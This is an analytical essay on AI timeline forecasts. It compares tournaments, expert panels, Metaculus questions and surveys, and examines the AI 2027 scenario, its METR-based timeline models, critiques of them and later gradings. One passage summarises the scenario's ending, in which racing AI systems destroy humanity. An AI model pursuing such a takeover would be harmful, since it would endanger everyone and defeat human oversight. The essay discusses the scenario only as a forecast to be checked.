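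### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It tested whether experts would change their answers after hearing from someone who disagreed, which surveys do not show. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, biological weapons, nuclear war or climate change, and others in existential risk generally.

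Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, moved to teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. The Institute paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon and for explanations that persuaded others. It used reciprocal scoring for questions that would resolve too late to score for accuracy.

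Very few people changed their minds. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. The following year, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together a smaller group of people with opposing views, and the gap between them also barely narrowed.

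The tournament also had a question about AGI, which would be resolved by whether Nick Bostrom said it existed. Superforecasters gave this about a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050, while experts gave it about 9% and 46%.

The 80 experts' higher estimates are not independent of one another. About four in ten of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to specialise in its risks, so that earlier belief may explain both the experts' knowledge and their alarm.

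By 2025, enough short-term questions had resolved to compare superforecasters with experts. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored 38 of them. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated how fast AI would improve and were too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as cheap green hydrogen.

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. Across four AI tests, they gave an average probability of about 10% to the results that occurred, compared with about 25% for the experts. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The Brier scores on that question, where lower is better, were about 0.95 for the superforecasters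 and 0.84 for the experts. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

The researchers then compared participants' accuracy so far with their views about the long-term risks and found no clear relationship. If the most accurate participants had tended to share one view, readers would have had a reason to prefer it. But the test could easily have missed a real relationship. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and the outcomes of the AI questions tended to be correlated, so those questions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

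### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

In 2025 the Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly puts new questions to 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute invited the panel's members, so the results depend on who it chose and who accepted, and a response rate like those AI Impacts reports would mean little.

In April and May 2026 the Institute asked about AGI using a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI counts as having arrived when most panellists agree that it exists. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's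 is 2047.

Journalists are likely to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which is wrong. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, with half of that chance falling before 2050, gives it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Her overall chance reaches 50% only some years later, when five-eighths of the 80% has accumulated.

In 2022 superforecasters were much more sceptical about AGI than experts, and their overall date for a 50% chance of AGI was well after 2050. Four years later, their conditional date is slightly earlier than the experts'. We cannot measure the shift exactly, because the question, the condition and many of the people have changed. But most of these superforecasters would probably not have accepted 2047 in 2022, so we should be less confident that they will still accept it in 2030.

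The Institute also concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compared forecasts with results in more detail in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

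His own forecasts underestimated the speed of progress too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

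The most striking miss concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI Impacts' respondents of December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed it, and Todd says that could take several years.

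Todd's comparison is one panellist's own tally, and it leans towards benchmarks and revenue, which can be checked quickly. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. That matters for the Institute's AGI question because a machine can solve hard problems with known answers and still fail at a job that depends on judging what a client wants. Forecasters who were too pessimistic about tests are therefore not necessarily as pessimistic about occupations.

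### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer and earn points when those questions resolve. The site has two long-running questions about AGI, and each requires a single system to pass four tests.

The easier question is when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. The system must converse by text well enough to win a prize for imitating people, and correctly answer 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous sentences. It must also beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. In Metaculus's July 2026 list, the median forecast from about 1,800 forecasters was 23 August 2028.

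The harder question does not include the video game or the SAT. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, and average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions in many subjects. It must also solve 90% of a set of programming problems on its first attempt, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. The median forecast from about 1,900 people was October 2032.

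In 2020 forecasters put the harder event about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 their median was 2031. They then moved it more than a year later, while AI was improving faster than almost anyone had predicted. The forecast date for weakly general AI, which was mostly 2026 or 2027 during 2023 and 2024, has also moved later.

The details of the questions may explain this better than any new doubt about AI. The companies that could build a qualifying system have no commercial reason to make it play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the contest behind the imitation prize no longer runs, so forecasters have to predict whether anyone will organise the tests. On the harder question, leading models are at or near the required level on exams and programming, so the date depends largely on the robot requirement. Precise conditions make these questions scorable, but after a few years the questions may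 no longer measure what people wanted to know.

### What the spread of dates means

The table puts the latest dates next to what would have to happen.

| Source | Event | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, none needing a robot | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including building a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
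| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Who is asked and how the question is worded can affect forecast dates more than the difficulty of the event does. AI Impacts' respondents expect AI to do every task, including physical ones, before the Institute's experts expect it to excel at every desk job, even though doing every task looks harder.

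Experts within each group also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. Anyone who adopts one expert's range of dates will therefore be too confident. If the two halves are equal, a range that allows for both should be about 40% wider, since the square root of 2 is 1.41. In the December 2024 answers on extinction or permanent loss of human control, the lowest quarter said 1% or less and the highest quarter said 25% or more. Hanania discusses these answers in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

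Many researchers now accept that human-level machines are likely this century, but they disagree about the decade. Large majorities in the recent polls expect AGI eventually, and only 4% of the Cybernews respondents called it impossible. In 2016, a quarter of the AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's survey said "never" to superintelligence, though that is a higher bar than AGI.

That agreement is stronger evidence if people reached it independently. Suppose each of 1,800 forecasters is typically wrong by 20 years. If their errors were unrelated, they would mostly cancel, and the average forecast would typically be wrong by about six months. But if any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about 11 years, and adding more people would barely improve it. The average of all 1,800 forecasts would then be about as accurate as the average of three or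 four independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation, but 0.3 is not an extreme guess for people who read the same news and use the same benchmarks.

Metaculus generally shows forecasters the current median, so newcomers can copy it. AI Impacts' respondents answer privately, which makes copying harder, but many have probably seen the earlier surveys in the news. Safety specialists are even more closely connected. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) calls them "a small world" and notes that two of the most prominent forecasters are married to each other.

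One piece of evidence can move many forecasts at once, as happened in a recent wave of alarm. On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders could not check the estimate. However many forecasters changed their dates because of it, their changes reflect only one new observation.

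### From two years to twenty-five

Experts and superforecasters have both expected AI to progress more slowly than it has, so one could shorten their long-range forecasts by the same factor. Todd expected AI to take about five years to reach a score on FrontierMath that it nearly reached in one. Dividing the Institute's 24 years by five would put AGI in about 2031.

The calculation assumes that AI will master the last difficult jobs at the same rate as a mathematics test, and there is no evidence for that. Companies work hard on well-known benchmarks, and machines can practise mathematics easily because they can often check the answers. The panellists of spring 2026 had also seen the surprises of 2025, so they may have made part of the correction themselves. A reader could reasonably treat the experts' forecast of 2050 as more likely too late than too early, but the record does not show by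 how many years.

The record also doesn't show whom to trust about the far future. Knowledge of AI helped forecasters with questions about AI over three years, while the superforecasters' skill, shown mostly on politics and economics, carried over poorly. Over twenty-five years, the outcome may depend on things neither group has practised predicting, such as whether governments halt development or investors lose patience. Most of the AI researchers in these surveys have never had their forecasts scored. Scoring them on questions due in two or three years would at least identify those who are badly calibrated, and AI Impacts already has eight years of their answers to start from.

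## How are detailed scenarios such as AI 2027 checked?

A forecaster can also describe the approach to a singularity month by month, so that readers can start checking the forecast long before the singularity is due. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. The systems become superhuman programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race with China continues and the machines destroy humanity, and another in which people slow down in time. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, referred to the scenario in an interview soon after it appeared.

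Each added detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. The title also suggests more confidence in 2027 than they had. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and each later year slightly less than the one before, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median, the year by which the total chance reaches 50%, is 2030 or later. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* lists medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for the programming milestone, depending on the forecaster.

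### From task lengths to a date

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, published alongside the scenario, estimates when a leading company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend that METR measures.

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the success rate on the curve is 50%. A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

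METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but since 2024 it has doubled about every four. To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster also needs a threshold, the horizon at which an AI counts as a superhuman coder. If the best model is at 16 hours and the threshold is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the horizon must grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. The table shows how many months it would take to reach this threshold, and one of three working years, under different assumptions.

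| First doubling takes | To 2,000 hours, steady doubling | To 6,000 hours, steady doubling | To 2,000 hours, each doubling 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 months | 34 months | 21 months |
| 5.5 months | 38 months | 47 months | 29 months |
| 7 months | 49 months | 60 months | 36 months |

Nobody knows the right threshold. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. With a starting time horizon of 16 hours, those two changes would reduce the time needed to reach the threshold from 47 months to 28.

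The model also assumes that AI will speed up research before it can replace programmers. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast on average, 28 months' worth of progress would take about 19 months.

The second method starts from the date when AI is expected to master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for each gap between those tasks and a real engineer's job. A critic objected in *Comments on AI 2027* that people are bad at listing such gaps, and that new gaps appear once AI closes the old ones. One respondent argued that earlier tests had more obviously fallen short of real work, but conceded that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, which rather supports the critic's point.

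### A curve that bends upwards

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) criticised the forecast in detail. titotal, a pseudonymous writer, is a computational physicist and not an AI specialist, but the model was only about 300 lines of code. Much of the critique concerns the *superexponential* version of the first method, in which doubling times keep shrinking, as they do in hyperbolic growth.

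If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The forecast date then depends little on what AI can do now. If the best model's horizon were 16 seconds instead of 16 hours, the forecast date for a 2,000-hour horizon would be nearly four years later with steady doubling, but only about 14 months later with the superexponential curve.

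titotal argued that the authors had not justified this shape, and that their supposedly exponential alternative was not exponential either, because the assumed research speed-up bent it too. The critique also objected to the parameters and to the poor fit with past data. An independent writer reports in *The practical value of flawed models* having set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, because it looked suspicious.

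titotal acknowledged that Lifland and his co-authors were open to criticism. Lifland checked the critique for errors, and in June he released a new version of the model that lengthened his forecast somewhat. titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The authors defended the model as the "least bad" one available and said that publishing it let people like titotal examine their reasoning. titotal replied that people should not base decisions on a model unless it has a strong conceptual justification or fits existing data well.

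*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a blogger's response, argues that titotal sometimes expected the forecast to fit past data too closely. That may be true of the oldest data, since a forecast about coding agents does not have to match the weak models of 2019. But the predicted date depended heavily on the shape of the curve, so that shape needed more support than the forecasters' intuition.

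Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests such shapes by fitting several curves to part of the record and checking how well each predicts the rest. METR's horizon is one of three measures that show clear acceleration since 2023. Across the three, two separate straight-line trends predicted best (on a logarithmic scale for the horizon). The speed-up appears to be due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports a single increase in speed more than a curve that keeps bending, although a gentle bend would be hard to distinguish from two straight lines.

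In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the one described in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later, largely because the project expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

### Success half the time

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*. He has also objected to METR's 50% standard. A programmer who fails half the time needs someone to check all their work, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to when a company could dismiss its engineers.

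METR also publishes an 80% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview it was about 4 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. The difference is two doublings, or eight months at the recent rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the 80% horizon for their thresholds, so the objection applies less to them than to people who quote the 50% chart. But even 80% may be too lenient. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* discusses software jobs that would take people months but are easy to check and need few new ideas. It puts the 90% horizon for such jobs nearer to hours or days.

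METR warned in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Once a model can do nearly all of the tasks, its score depends on the few longest ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

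According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can check a new research direction as quickly as a computer can check code or a mathematical answer.

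Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a harsher comparison, using figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on tasks that came up in their own research. At OpenAI, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an allowance for unclear or impossible requests. At Google, it did so on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, and those in the original AI 2027 forecast were more than 100 times as long.

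Part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a task's field may be up to ten times faster. After allowing for this, METR's scale and the companies' figures still differ by a factor of three or four.

The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters more for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human effort, up from 23% in March. This suggests that their 50% horizon was around two hours, which would be several times their 80% horizon. That ratio is probably larger than on METR's tasks, likely because AI fails many short tasks when information is missing or tools are faulty. Success also varied widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished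 models.

Naam is right that we shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of a real job. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The slower growth could be a bigger problem for the forecasts, because they depend on the growth rate. But at METR's recent rate, the horizon would double only once in those four months, which is too short a period to establish a different trend.

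### The authors mark their own work

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened. It scored the pace of progress on each measurable prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | Scenario | Result |
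|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The score depends on which forecast is used for comparison and how the predictions are averaged. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the authors' original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on a graph they had shared, which contained an error. They got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have been 75%, but seven were about computing power, which they thought deserved less weight.

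They then stretched the rest of the timetable by the same factor. The scenario's rapid rise to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this becomes 32 months, which moves the start from the beginning of 2027 to the end of that year and the finish to mid-2029. This method tests only the scenario's speed, and assumes that later events will happen in the predicted order with the same relative gaps between them.

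The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace but admitted that some had been easy. For instance, their account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They also noted some errors. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, but the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at two months at most.

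*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside grading of the scenario, found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. It called these predictions "substantially vindicated", but conceded that they were the easiest to verify. Events predicted to take about five months therefore took about six, which is roughly 83% of the predicted pace.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the mark to between 70 and 90%. They had also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the two marks are not directly comparable. The scenario's political predictions had been less accurate than its technical ones. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American company is secure against organised criminals and disgruntled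 staff. They saw no sign of the first and did not think the companies deserved credit for the second. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

Academics did little of this checking. Marcus and Kapoor commented in the press, but independent writers such as titotal and Naam produced much of the detailed criticism, and METR and Epoch AI supplied measurements. AI 2027 has a public spreadsheet of its results, so outsiders can dispute each grade. But its forecasters chose which predictions to count, and nobody appears to have regraded the whole set independently.

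### How the dates moved

The authors' medians moved later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last event is harder to achieve than the first two. It means a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

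By August the authors no longer relied only on time horizons, partly because they were unsure whether any finite horizon would amount to full automation. Their preferred alternative was *coding uplift*, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for full automation at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If present uplift is only 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest credible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

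Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue "independently" gave almost the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the authors acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them.

The change in November came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They estimated that this was five months ahead of the scenario, although the scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1.7 also covers progress from using more chips, which AI does not necessarily speed up. If half of progress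 comes from using more chips, software research has to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. Such a surprising result suggests a problem with the model, the estimate or both. The authors mostly blamed the model, but METR's estimate was also very uncertain, and METR said it would not be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the bottom of that range, with the same 80% share, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24.

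The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be right if the extra money went to experiments, data or staff.

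### The part that has not happened yet

Accurate early predictions would be strong evidence for the whole scenario only if people who reject it had predicted something else. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect AGI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to the remaining work. Epoch did find that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so the results provide some evidence. But if believers in a fast takeoff had given the observed results a 60% chance and sceptics had given them 40%, a reader who started with a 10% belief in the fast takeoff should move only to about 14%.

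AI 2027's boldest claim is that AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 could not test this claim. METR's estimate is more relevant because it concerns AI speeding up AI research. But people at Anthropic still directed the work, so the estimate doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating without them or slow down as the easier improvements ran out.

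Some of the AI 2027 authors' forecasts can soon be checked. In November they gave between a 35% and a 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August Kokotajlo had given a 90% chance that coding would be fully automated by April 2030, so a later date would be a bad miss for him. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, so his forecast is much harder to discredit.

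All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, but the forecasters are urging companies to slow it. If there is a pause, the forecasts will be impossible to score, because nobody will know whether 2027 would have been the right year without it.
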